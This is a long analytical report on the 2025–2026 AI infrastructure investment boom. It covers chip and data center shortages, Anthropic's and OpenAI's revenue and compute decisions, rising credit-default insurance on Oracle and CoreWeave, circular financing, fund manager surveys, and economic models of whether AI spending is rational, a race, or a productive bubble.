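Microsoft's retreat hurt the rest of the industry much less than TSMC's unbuilt factories did, because rivals could use the sites Microsoft abandoned. TD Cowen found that Google had taken over capacity that Microsoft gave up abroad and that Meta had done the same in the United States.

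### How a correct forecast can bankrupt a lab

The same choice is riskier for an AI lab, because it has no large older business to cover the losses from a mistake. In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei why Anthropic wasn't buying far more compute. Amodei had said that AI systems might match a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years, and the work of such systems would be worth trillions of dollars.

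Amodei answered that he was confident about capability, though he called the one-to-three-year timeline a hunch. He was much less sure how long customers would take to turn that capability into revenue, and thought it could be one year, two, or even five.

He said Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold each year and was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. At that pace it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Data centers take a year or two to build, so Anthropic would have to order capacity for the end of 2027 almost immediately. If it committed to $1 trillion of compute a year for five years, or $5 trillion in total, and revenue then came to $800 billion, he said, no hedge could save the company.

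Revenue of $800 billion would be 80 times what Anthropic was earning when it placed the order, but $200 billion a year less than the compute bill, before salaries. Revenue would reach only $250 billion if growth were fivefold instead of tenfold, and $100 billion if the tenfold growth came a year late.

Amodei also gave a simplified model of a lab's finances, in which each dollar of compute that serves customers brings in three dollars of revenue. Suppose the lab reserves half of its compute for training and research, shifts any unused customer capacity to research, and has no costs besides compute. The table shows its yearly profit or loss at the end of 2027 for three sizes of compute order.

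| Compute ordered, per year | Tenfold growth (demand of $1,000 billion) | Fivefold growth ($250 billion) | Tenfold growth, a year late ($100 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 billion | Breaks even | Loses $750 billion | Loses $900 billion |
| $300 billion | Earns $150 billion, turns away $550 billion of business | Loses $50 billion | Loses $200 billion |
| $100 billion | Earns $50 billion, turns away $850 billion | Earns $50 billion, turns away $100 billion | Breaks even |

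The largest order does not earn a profit even when the forecast is right, because serving $1 trillion of demand takes only $333 billion of compute and the rest of the order goes to research. A lab that places such an order is therefore betting mostly on the value of better models. The smallest order never loses money, but if growth continues, a lab that places it leaves 85 percent of the market to others.

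Patel objected that a lab gains a lot from buying $1 trillion of compute if a competitor is buying as much. Amodei answered that the competitor might go bankrupt first. Who is right depends on whether a lab that falls behind for a year can catch up, and neither offered evidence on that.

Amodei's argument also assumes that a lab can't escape its contracts, but a lab might renegotiate them or sublet some of the capacity. That would help if only one lab had misjudged its growth, but if customers everywhere were slow to adopt AI, every lab would try to sublet at once. The price of computing could collapse, as the price of long-haul bandwidth did after 2000.

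He was less cautious about the industry as a whole. He expected it to add 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and to roughly triple that amount each year, reaching about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At his estimate of $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt each year, 300 gigawatts would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. If each lab orders cautiously and the industry still builds this much, cloud companies and their lenders will be taking the risk that the labs have declined.

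### What buying too little costs

Anthropic chose to accept a limit on its growth. Amodei said the company had bought enough computing capacity to serve a strong rise in demand, but not another full year of tenfold growth. If demand did grow that fast, Anthropic would have to turn customers away or take capacity from its researchers.

Amodei said that labs become profitable when they underestimate demand, but that this leaves them short of compute for research. To illustrate his model, suppose a lab pays $100 billion a year for compute and plans to use half of it for customers, who pay $150 billion. It makes a profit of $50 billion. If customers want $210 billion of service instead, the lab can serve them by moving $20 billion of compute from research. Its profit rises to $110 billion, but its researchers have 40 percent less compute than planned.

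That shortage may do limited damage. Amodei argued that returns on training compute diminish, so raising research's share of a large budget from 50 to 70 percent would improve the next model only a little. But by the same reasoning, a cut from 50 to 30 percent would do more harm than the increase would do good, because it is a larger proportional change.

### Chips without a place to run

Low expectations are one cause of the shortages, along with problems in getting power, permits and equipment. Companies have an interest in which cause people blame. In February 2025 Microsoft reportedly cited delays in power and construction to justify canceling leases. TD Cowen's analysts called this a tactic that Meta had also used, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Microsoft Scraps Multiple Data Center Leases* (2025).

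Cloud companies told Wei in January 2026 that they had begun planning their power supply five or six years earlier, and that the bottleneck was TSMC's silicon. By October TSMC had sent staff to the United States to inspect data center construction and power supply, according to ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США, чтобы оценить действительно ли местным ЦОД нужно* (2026). ServerNews cites a June report that builders had started work on only half of the American data centers due to open in 2026.

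Other delays had nothing to do with anyone's forecast of AI. In September 2026 the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, voted to pause new data center applications, according to a headline from DCD, a trade publication. In October Microsoft trimmed its spending forecast because of late deliveries by outside developers. In November the International Energy Agency said that slow grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment were among the limits on data center growth, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*.

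| What was short | Evidence of low expectations | Evidence of other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Two of the three big makers had cut investment by 2023 | Makers moved production to high-bandwidth memory |
| Advanced processors | TSMC's investment was flat in 2023 and 2024 | Chipmaking equipment was still scarce in October 2026 |
| Microsoft's data centers | It dropped 2 gigawatts of projects in 2024 and 2025 | Developers delivered late in 2026 |
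| American data centers in general | Little | Late construction, local opposition and slow grid connections |

Some of the evidence fits either explanation. TSMC raised its sales forecast in October 2026 but left its spending plan unchanged. It may have been cautious, or it may have been unable to get enough machines to spend faster. Equipment may be scarce because its makers, who also have to build factories ahead of orders, had low expectations of demand. Permits and grid connections are different, since even a builder with a perfect forecast would have had to wait for a county board or a utility.

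A company with chips for ten data centers and power for seven can open only seven, and more chips won't help. TSMC said in October that demand exceeded its supply even after it had allowed for power, construction and its customers' finances. 박 reported that TSMC expected supply to be even tighter in 2027, while ServerNews wrote that TSMC didn't directly answer whether it would be. TSMC's assessment is probably the best available, because it sees the orders of nearly every large buyer. But if many of the sites where construction had not begun in June stay empty, some of the extra chips TSMC's customers wanted would have gone into storage.

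### What the caution prevented and what it delayed

TSMC knows what each of its customers has ordered, at least for advanced processors, and it can refuse to build enough to fill every order at once. British railway companies and American fiber networks had no such supplier, and each shipping firm in the ten-firm example ordered ships without knowing what the other nine would order. Orders are an imperfect guide to what buyers need, because buyers who expect rationing may ask for more, so Wei had good reason to question the cloud companies himself.

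Chipmakers' caution has probably limited overbuilding, because companies could not install processors that had not been made, but it has also slowed the growth of computing capacity. So far the delay is easier to see than the benefit, since customers were still asking for more chips in late 2026 and TSMC had underestimated its own sales. The benefit would become visible only if demand weakened, and then only as avoided losses. The effect on AI progress is smaller than the shortage suggests, because data center delays would have kept some of the missing chips out of use, and labs can partly protect their research by serving fewer customers.

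TSMC is becoming less cautious. In October Wei said that it was expanding at an unprecedented pace, with about 25 projects under way worldwide. Analysts surveyed by Bloomberg forecast on average that it would invest $75 billion in 2027, while UBS forecast $90 billion. The semiconductor analyst Lu Hsing-chih doubted that even $100 billion a year would be enough (黃, 2026, *年年砸千億美元仍不夠？*). On December 4 TSMC added $100 billion to the $265 billion it had already promised to invest in the United States (Deutscher, 2026, *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure*).

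Much of the new capacity will open in 2028 or later, when the demand that persuaded Wei may have changed. Analysts at Morningstar suspected that TSMC was vague about dates for its Arizona plans so that it could slow down if AI construction did.

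## Revenue figures and lenders' doubts in autumn 2026

TSMC's customers were still asking for more chips in October 2026, but lenders had begun to charge some of the companies that use those chips much more for loans. Lenders' doubts grew within a week of a correction to OpenAI's annualized revenue, a figure that many investors had treated as the clearest sign of what customers will pay for AI.

### Seventy billion or fifty

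Annualized revenue is revenue from a short period projected over a full year. A company that took in $5 million last month has annualized revenue of $60 million, whether or not it actually earns that much over the year. In late September, news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached about $70 billion. On October 8, Mills (2026) put it at $50 billion in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. The higher figure had come from OpenAI, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026).

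The difference came from how OpenAI counted sales through partners, not from lost sales. These partners are mainly cloud companies that offer a lab's models to their own customers and keep part of the price. When a customer pays $100 this way, Anthropic records the whole $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. American accounting rules allow both methods, depending on who controls the relationship with the customer and who has to deliver the service. Investors wanted a number they could compare with Anthropic's, so OpenAI gave them one that counted partner sales in full.

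Suppose a lab sells $4 million of service a month directly, and cloud companies sell another $2 million, of which the lab gets a quarter.

| | Partner sales counted in full | Only the lab's share counted |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sales | $4.0 million | $4.0 million |
| Partner sales | $2.0 million | $0.5 million |
| Revenue for the month | $6.0 million | $4.5 million |
| Annualized revenue | $72 million | $54 million |

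The lab's profit is the same in both columns. The full count measures demand for AI better because it is what customers pay, but the smaller count is more useful to lenders, who need to know whether the lab can pay its bills. OpenAI's $20 billion gap implies that its partners were keeping about that much each year. If OpenAI received a quarter of partner sales, customers were spending nearly $27 billion a year through partners.

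AI shares fell on the news (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). This reaction made more sense for people who owned shares in companies that rent computers to OpenAI than for people judging demand. Investors had repeated a revenue figure without its definition, much as fiber investors had repeated the claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days, but this time the correction came in about two weeks.

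### Two flat months

OpenAI's annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly 20 percent below the company's target, according to a Wall Street Journal story described in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). That puts the target at about $62 billion. Revenue had grown 50 percent between the second and third quarters, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

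The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports actual third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, which is consistent with these figures. If annualized revenue rose by half during the quarter to reach $50 billion, it started at about $33 billion and averaged about $41 billion, which works out to a little over $10 billion for the three months. So the $50 billion figure looks sound, and the stall after September was an abrupt change.

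The Journal's sources mainly blamed OpenAI's revenue shortfall on the poor reception of GPT-6.2. But OpenAI released that model in mid-November, and *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles* (Faisal, 2026) notes that customer spending in October was also below the company's expectations. Competition probably explains more of the shortfall. Anthropic has won many business customers, and Google's latest model was taking market share.

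OpenAI replied that it was "rapidly growing" and that its annualized revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter, and it pointed to its advertising and cybersecurity products. The doubling happened before the two months in question, so it does not contradict the report. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year, and a person familiar with its finances told Fortune that it has $130 billion. At that rate the money would last almost three years, but OpenAI has also promised to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft alone.

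### What it costs to insure the debt

A company's bondholders can insure their bonds with a credit default swap. They pay a yearly premium, and the seller covers the loss if the company fails to repay. On October 14, the premium for five-year insurance on Oracle's debt reached a record $2.88 per $100 of bonds, according to *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles*, a Reuters story carried by KSL.

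A premium implies a rough probability of default. Traders usually assume that bondholders recover 40 percent of their money after a default, so the seller would pay out $60 on each $100. At a premium of $2.88, the seller breaks even if the chance of default each year is 2.88/60, or 4.8 percent. The chance that the company gets through five years without defaulting is then 0.952⁵, or 78 percent, which leaves a 22 percent chance of default.

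| Borrower | Date (2026) | Yearly premium per $100 of bonds | Implied chance of default within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Mid-July | $1.98 | 15% |
| Oracle | October 14 | $2.88 | 22% |
| Oracle | December 4 | $3.85 | 28% |
| SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI | October 14 | $4.24 | 31% |
| CoreWeave | October 14 | More than $10 | About 60% or more |

These percentages are too high as forecasts, because sellers also charge for taking the risk. Premiums also rise when more people want insurance, and *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* (DiMauro, 2026) reported in October that investors were buying it heavily. The rise in Oracle's premium is more informative than its level.

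CoreWeave loses money and owes nearly $50 billion. Its shares fell 15 percent on October 14. The yield on one of its bonds, meaning the return to someone who buys it at the current price, rose from 10 percent in July to 15 percent, according to a passage from The Economist in Econbrowser's *Insurance for AI Hyperscaler Debt, et al* (2026). A company that builds with borrowed money has to keep borrowing, and a higher yield raises the interest it must pay on new bonds, though not on those it has already sold. Borrowing another $10 billion would cost CoreWeave about $1.5 billion a year instead of $1 billion.

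In July the rating agency S&P cut Oracle to BBB-, one notch above junk. According to 赵's *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*, S&P had repeatedly underestimated how much Oracle would need to spend up front on AI. Oracle has about $117 billion of bonds in Bloomberg's index of investment-grade American corporate debt, the most of any non-financial company. Many bond funds can hold only investment-grade debt, so another downgrade would force some of them to sell. On December 4, after the news about OpenAI's revenue, Oracle's shares fell 7.8 percent and the yield on its 2031 bonds reached 8.47 percent, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*.

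Insurance on Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia also became more expensive than ever in October, though it still cost far less than Oracle's. Lenders were distinguishing companies with large profits from companies that need AI customers to pay on time.

Some companies found it harder to raise money. Fierce Network's *Hyperscalers face growing investor doubts over AI data center spending spree* reported that investors sought to buy 4.7 times as much as Alphabet offered in February, but only 1.6 times as much as Amazon offered in July. Amazon still sold everything it offered. In early December, OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion share sale at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after cutting both the amount and the valuation.

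### Higher budgets for 2027

Forecasts of spending kept rising anyway. In early November analysts expected Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta to spend $1.04 trillion in 2027, according to a note from the investment bank Jefferies summarized in JRJ's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026). That is about 40 percent more than the four companies plan to spend in 2026.

A bigger budget does not always buy proportionally more computing. According to JRJ's *2027年全球前九大超大型云端服务供应商资本支出总额有望突破1.5万亿美元* (2026), TrendForce raised its 2027 capital spending forecast for nine companies because of higher server prices, parts shortages, and suppliers who want payment in advance. Higher prices make the same machines more expensive, and advance payments move later spending into 2027. Neither is evidence that executives had become more optimistic about AI.

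Jefferies also found that credit spreads, the extra interest lenders demand over government debt, had widened markedly, and that investors were growing less willing to finance AI projects. Its strategist Christopher Wood thought the spending race might peak in 2026 or at least pause. The forecasts can hold for a while even if the lenders' doubts are justified, because the four biggest spenders still pay for most of their building from their own profits. Lenders have more power over Oracle, CoreWeave and the developers who build for them.

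### Amazon's investment and Amazon's sales

Amazon's dealings with OpenAI show how circular financing, in which a supplier funds its own customer, works in practice.

1. In November 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon. A cloud company adds such a contract to its backlog, the business that customers have signed for but not yet received.
2. In February 2026 Amazon announced plans to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Buying shares is not an operating cost, so the payment does not reduce Amazon's operating profit.
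3. OpenAI runs its software on Amazon's servers and pays the bill. Amazon records the payment as cloud revenue.
4. Amazon's cloud business grows faster, which helps to justify a larger budget for data centers.

If Amazon invests the full amount, OpenAI could pay for the whole 2025 contract with that money and have $12 billion left over. But OpenAI can spend the money elsewhere, and it may buy more from Amazon than it first agreed.

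This distorts reported growth. Suppose a cloud company had sales of $100 billion last year, all to ordinary customers. This year those customers spend $120 billion, and a lab spends $10 billion that the cloud company has just invested in it. The company reports growth of 30 percent, but spending by ordinary customers grew only 20 percent.

The $10 billion is real revenue, because the lab uses the computers, partly to serve people who pay for its models. By a rough estimate, OpenAI's customers covered less than half of its costs in the third quarter. It had $10 billion of revenue and, according to Landymore, an operating loss of $13.5 billion, so its costs were about $23.5 billion. Investors, some of them also suppliers, have to pay for the rest.

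Looking at one supplier at a time can miss circular financing. Microsoft's recent sales to OpenAI hardly look circular, because Microsoft has given the lab very little new money, but OpenAI can pay Microsoft with money from Amazon. If OpenAI failed, Amazon would lose its investment and a large customer at the same time, as telecom equipment makers did when the start-ups they had lent to went bankrupt.

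### What fund managers told Bank of America

Bank of America's monthly survey of fund managers ran from November 6 to 12 and covered 169 people who together manage $461 billion, according to Eastmoney's *美银全球基金经理调查：科技股净超配比例现2006年以来最大降幅* (2026). The survey reports a "net overweight" in technology, which is the percentage of managers who hold more technology shares than their benchmark minus the percentage who hold less. This figure fell from 37 to 12 percentage points in a month, the largest drop since June 2006.

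HedgeCo Insights' *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) reports that only 16 percent of the fund managers surveyed wanted companies to increase capital spending, the lowest share since May 2020. Asked where a credit crisis was most likely to start, 38 percent chose hyperscalers' bonds and 30 percent chose private credit. Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026) reports that the share who named an AI bubble as the biggest risk to the world economy rose from 23 percent in October to 34 percent.

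The newest figure for the share of managers who think companies are overspending on AI is 38 percent, from the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, which relayed a Bloomberg story. The figure for hyperscalers' bonds is also 38 percent, so one of the outlets may have attached the number to the wrong question. If it is right, most managers did not say that companies were overspending, though few wanted them to spend more.

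Fifty-two percent of the managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. One company could announce a cut while the hyperscalers' total spending kept rising, and the cause could be as ordinary as the late deliveries behind Microsoft's October trim.

The managers' investments suggested less alarm than their answers did. More of them were still overweight in technology shares than underweight, and they kept just 3.6 percent of their assets in cash. Only 3 percent predicted a recession. They also answered before Nvidia's November results and the news that OpenAI's revenue had stalled.

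### The case that demand is real

Cloud companies have signed contracts for far more computing than they can deliver. Without OpenAI's entire $250 billion commitment, Microsoft's backlog in September 2026 would have been $427 billion, compared with the $298 billion it reported in early 2025 for all its customers, including OpenAI. The growth therefore does not depend on OpenAI alone, though some of the other customers may also be AI companies that rely on investors.

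Nvidia's results are strong but less informative about final demand. Its revenue reached $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported on November 17, about double the figure a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Data centers supplied about 93 percent of it, so nearly all the money came from companies building computing capacity rather than from people who use AI.

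Anthropic offers better evidence, because it sells mainly to businesses that use AI. It filed to go public in October, and its filing is more trustworthy than a leaked annualized figure because a company going public must publish audited accounts and can be sued over false statements. According to Landymore, Anthropic's operating losses over its history total less than OpenAI's $13.5 billion loss in a single quarter. Customers have therefore covered much more of Anthropic's costs than of OpenAI's.

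Anthropic had also reportedly told investors that it made an operating profit in the second quarter. Mills cautions that this figure left out pay in shares and mostly came before Anthropic signed computing deals that will cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

Investors paid $81 billion for Anthropic's shares in November, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and by December 4 the shares were trading 45 percent higher. Anthropic's shares were roughly flat that day, while CoreWeave fell 12 percent and Nvidia 8 percent. Nvidia's fall was also due to a Senate hearing the day before, at which its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified. Still, Anthropic's steady share price suggests that investors thought OpenAI was losing customers to its rivals and that businesses were not giving up on AI.

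That distinction does little to reassure Oracle's lenders, who need OpenAI in particular to pay. If it can't, another lab might take over the computers, as Google and Meta took over sites that Microsoft abandoned in 2025, but the new tenant would have no reason to accept the old rent.

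## What economic models say about the AI investment boom

In autumn 2026, lenders and fund managers had to judge AI companies' budgets without knowing how much AI would earn. Three economic models published that year approach this problem with different assumptions about belief. Wachter and Wachter assume that executives invest sensibly and infer their beliefs from their budgets. *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, treats the boom as a contest in which companies spend more than AI's likely returns would justify. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, shows how investors could overestimate those returns and still leave the economy permanently richer.

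### What the budgets imply

Wachter and Wachter asked how much more productive the AI sector would have to become for the planned spending to break even. In their model, a company buys equipment until the last dollar spent earns just the return its investors require. The amount of equipment worth owning rises in proportion to productivity, so if productivity triples, companies should triple their equipment, and their output will then triple too.

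The calculation takes four steps.

1. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022. Wachter and Wachter assume that this only replaced worn-out equipment, and that equipment loses a quarter of its value each year. The companies therefore owned 155 / 0.25 = $620 billion of it.
2. The same companies' actual and expected spending from 2024 to 2027 adds up to $2,452 billion.
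3. Suppose productivity rises by a factor of m and companies respond at once. In the first year they spend $155 billion on replacements and 620 × (m − 1) on additional equipment. In each of the next three years they spend 155 × m on replacements.
4. The total equals $2,452 billion if m = (2,452 / 620 + 0.75) / 1.75, which is 2.69.

Executives are therefore spending as if AI had made the sector about 2.7 times as productive. This multiple depends on spending in 2027, which Wachter and Wachter had to estimate. If spending stayed at the 2026 forecast of $755 billion, the multiple would be 2.4. It also varies between companies, from 2.0 at Amazon to 6.1 at Oracle, whose debt has become expensive to insure.

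The AI sector is only about 3 percent of the American economy, so one such jump in productivity would add about 5 percent to GDP. Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030.

| Further jumps | Chance | Added to GDP | AI's share of output | Yearly AI investment after 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% | $441 billion |
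| One | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1,186 billion |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3,192 billion |

Wachter and Wachter chose 50 percent to represent the greatest possible uncertainty, so the chances in the table are not evidence about AI. For later years, they infer a 4 percent yearly chance of another jump from the stock market's valuation in May 2026, so anyone who thinks shares were overpriced then has reason to doubt that estimate too.

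In the first row, executives' beliefs turn out to be right, yet yearly investment falls about 60 percent from the 2027 estimate because companies have finished expanding and only need replacements. This is a risk for suppliers, and it means that a sharp fall in spending would not prove that the boom had been a mistake. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection in which AI-related spending instead rises from $765 billion in 2026 to about $1.6 trillion in 2031.

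Jonathan Wachter works at Point72, an investment firm with a stake in how investors value AI companies. The paper includes a disclaimer that its views are not Point72's. Anyone can redo the 2.7 calculation from public figures, so his affiliation matters less for that figure than for the choice of scenarios.

### If managers are not maximizing value

The figure of 2.7 measures what executives would have to believe if they were investing to make money for their shareholders, not what AI has done. Wachter and Wachter describe the productivity boom as present "in investment data, but not yet in productivity data." If it never arrives, they write, the buildout will be the largest misallocation of capital in history.

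Economic models describe two ways in which spending could exceed what AI justifies. Executives may be too optimistic as a group, as the builders of fiber networks were, or companies may expect market shares that add up to more than the whole market. Spending could also be too low, because cautious managers and companies protecting a monopoly may invest less than they believe AI justifies.

To address the second possibility, Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation for each company as if it would be the only survivor, which produced the range from 2.0 to 6.1. The spending is therefore hard to explain without some belief in a large gain, but the whole sector may not gain as much. Revenue that Microsoft takes from Amazon can justify a Microsoft data center without adding to the two companies' combined revenue.

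### The fear of building too little

Executives have said that they worry more about spending too little than too much. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting, partly because Alphabet could use any surplus capacity elsewhere in its business. In September 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he thought spending too little was the greater risk.

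For example, suppose a company can spend $50 billion on data centers, and will lose all of it if AI disappoints. If the company doesn't build and AI succeeds, it loses profits instead. It might lose $50 billion of early profits if it has no rivals and can build a little later, but it might lose $450 billion if it has rivals, because its customers would have gone elsewhere for good.

If p is the chance that AI succeeds, the company should build when p × (loss from not building) is greater than (1 − p) × $50 billion. That means p must be above 50 percent if the company has no rivals, but only above 10 percent if it does.

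A race makes spending less sensitive to beliefs about AI capability. If an executive's confidence in AI fell from 80 percent to 20 percent, they would cancel the data centers if there were no race but keep them if there were. A race also weakens Wachter and Wachter's inference from spending to beliefs, since the executive would spend the same amount at either level of confidence.

Spending becomes more sensitive to beliefs about rivals. If the others stopped building, the loss from waiting would drop back to $50 billion, and the doubtful executive would cancel too. One company's cut could therefore lead others to cut, even if nobody had learned anything new about AI. The example assumes that the company can survive losing $50 billion. A wrong order could bankrupt a lab in the position Amodei described, so such a lab has good reason to demand much better odds.

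Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* makes the same argument with a thought experiment. According to the essay, if the world had only one AI company and it knew AI would matter as much as the internet, it would sensibly build slowly, wait for some revenue, see how cooling systems perform and put new power stations in the right places. Cloud companies build faster because each expansion by Microsoft pushes Amazon to respond, and vice versa. Land, power and labor are scarce, so a company that waits may lose them to a rival.

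The essay also gives a motive for overbuilding that has little to do with optimism. If only companies that can survive large write-offs can afford to compete, overbuilding protects the biggest ones from newcomers. Sequoia invests in start-ups, which benefit from cheap computing, and the essay describes the cloud companies' spending as effectively a subsidy for start-ups.

The pressure to spend is greatest for people who expect artificial general intelligence soon. The Nightly's *What if the AI investment boom faces a chill that shocks markets*, reprinted from The Economist, describes investors who think the first company to build it could earn unimaginable returns, which would leave little reason to spend cautiously.

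### How much a race could waste

*The AI investment race* estimates the waste from such a contest. Companies compete for a few dominant positions, and each ignores how its spending hurts the others' chances. Using company accounts and disclosed deals, the paper estimates that investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level, under assumptions it calls conservative. The ratio rises to about 3 if demand responds less to price, probably because cheaper computing then attracts few new users and companies fill new data centers mainly by taking each other's customers. The shipping model had a similar result.

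Those ratios can be put into Wachter and Wachter's formula to see how much of the 2.7 might come from racing.

| Assumption about spending in 2024–2027 | Spending that expected returns explain | Implied rise in productivity |
|---|---|---|
| No waste from racing | $2,452 billion | 2.7 times |
| Spending is 1.5 times the efficient level | $1,635 billion | 1.9 times |
| Spending is 3 times the efficient level | $817 billion | 1.2 times |

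Combining the two models this way is rough, because they define efficient investment differently. But it shows that the same budgets are consistent with a belief in either a very large productivity gain or quite a modest one, depending on how strongly companies are racing.

The BIS model also includes debt, while Wachter and Wachter assume that companies can always raise the money they need. AI hardware is specialized, so a company that has to sell it in a slump will find few buyers, and the losses grow with the amount borrowed. Ordering early to get ahead of rivals makes a bust more likely, because companies commit money before they know what AI will earn. Circular financing can then spread one company's failure to others.

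The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* compares two outcomes of such a contest. In one, AI brings in all the revenue companies hoped for. In the other, AI is half as productive as expected and lenders withdraw some of their money. The halving is an assumption, not a forecast. The more companies commit, the less the sector has left after paying for construction and debt, and in the bad outcome it can lose money overall. *Financing the AI boom*, which BIS economists published six months before the race paper, judged the risks to the economy and the financial system to be moderate.

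The model's weakest assumption may be that only a few companies will end up with most of the revenue. RAND, a research organization, describes an unsettled debate about whether rivals will eventually erode a leader's advantage by imitating it, or whether artificial general intelligence could let a leader entrench itself permanently.

The evidence so far mostly suggests that rivals can imitate the leader. DeepSeek matched a leading American model within months, and *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, reports that open-weight models now come close to the best ones at a fraction of the training cost. If leads keep eroding, companies are racing for a smaller prize than they believe, and the waste could be larger than the model's estimate. They would keep racing as long as their executives believed in the larger prize.

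### How a mistake could pay off

Caballero's model starts from the price investors put on equipment and buildings. Tobin's q is that price divided by the cost of replacing them. If a data center costs $1 billion to build and investors value it at $1.5 billion, q is 1.5, and companies have a strong reason to build another.

In Caballero's numerical example, the capital stock grows at an annual rate of 0.4 × ln(q) − 0.05, where 0.05 is the share that wears out each year. When q is 1.5, capital grows about 11 percent a year. When q is 1.13, companies build only enough to replace what wears out.

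AI capital does work that people used to do, which moves income from workers to the owners of capital. As these owners get richer, they save more, which lowers the interest rate and makes it worthwhile to hold more capital. Once AI capital passes a threshold, this process sustains itself. In the example, the economy has to increase its capital by 11 percent to cross the threshold, and it then settles 33 percent above where it began.

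In this model, investors with accurate beliefs never move the economy from a low level of capital to a high one, because the high asset prices that would fund the construction are justified only if the capital already exists. A period of excessive optimism can move it there. Investors who overestimate returns raise Tobin's q, the market value of capital relative to its replacement cost, and companies respond by building.

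Optimism fades as returns disappoint. If investors begin by believing that AI capital earns x₀ percentage points a year more than it really does, the error that remains after t years is

x(t) = x₀ / (1 + h₀t)

Here h₀ is how fast investors learn at first. Learning slows over time because each new piece of evidence counts for less as evidence accumulates. Suppose one group of investors starts with 4 points of optimism and an h₀ of 0.5, and another starts with 8 points and an h₀ of 2.

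| Years | Starts at 4 points, learns slowly | Starts at 8 points, learns quickly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.9 |

The milder optimism matches the intense optimism after exactly one year and is stronger from then on, but the total construction it finances takes longer to catch up. If building each year were proportional to optimism, the intensely optimistic group would stay ahead in total construction until the end of the fourth year. Intense optimism is therefore more useful if the threshold is close, and durable optimism is more useful if it is far away.

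The boom succeeds if capital crosses the threshold before optimism becomes too weak to support the high prices. Share prices still fall afterward, but the economy keeps the larger stock of capital. If optimism fades too early, prices drop suddenly and capital shrinks back to its original level.

Caballero illustrates both outcomes with investors who start 5 points too optimistic. Their error takes 20 years to halve in the successful case (h₀ = 0.05) and one year in the failed case (h₀ = 1). Caballero chose these values as illustrations, not to match the AI boom, but 20 years is a long time to expect investors to stay patient.

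Capital owners bear the cost in either case, much as British railway shareholders did. They consume less during the boom to pay for construction, and then the price of their investments falls. Wages never drop below their starting level, even if the boom fails, and end up higher if it succeeds. This wage result is optimistic because, in the model, every worker whose task AI takes over finds another job at the going wage.

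The models also differ on interest rates. Caballero expects them to rise during the boom, then settle lower than before because rich owners save so much. Wachter and Wachter expect the rate on safe loans to end up about half a percentage point higher, because people who expect to be richer save less. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, whom Caballero cites, found that long-term government bond yields fell around major AI model releases. That fits Caballero's account, but Wachter and Wachter point out that faster growth would make government debt safer, which could also lower yields.

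### Chips, track and fiber

*AI speculative boom* (Johnson and Novelli, 2025) separates booms that leave something useful behind, such as railways, from those that don't. Chips are the main difficulty for any hopeful comparison between the AI boom and earlier ones. Railway track and buried fiber could still be useful if customers took years to arrive, but chips lose value much sooner because they wear out and because newer ones do more work for the same electricity.

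| Yearly loss of value | Left after 4 years | Left after 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (Caballero's example) | 81% | 54% |
| 25% (Wachter and Wachter's AI equipment) | 32% | 3% |

Odlyzko's figures imply that internet traffic took roughly twelve years to fill the fiber network built in the 1990s. If demand for AI took that long to catch up with capacity, almost none of today's computing equipment would still be in service.

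Nobody knows the right depreciation rate for chips. Wachter and Wachter use a life of four years, while Alphabet's accounts assume six for servers. On $100 billion of servers, a four-year life means a yearly cost of $25 billion and a six-year life about $17 billion, so the choice has a large effect on reported profit. Some industry experts cited in Sequoia Capital's essay think nobody will ever train a frontier model twice in the same data center, because the chips will be out of date by then. But older chips can still serve users, so companies have good reason to keep them running in a shortage like that of 2026. In a glut, companies would retire the older chips first.

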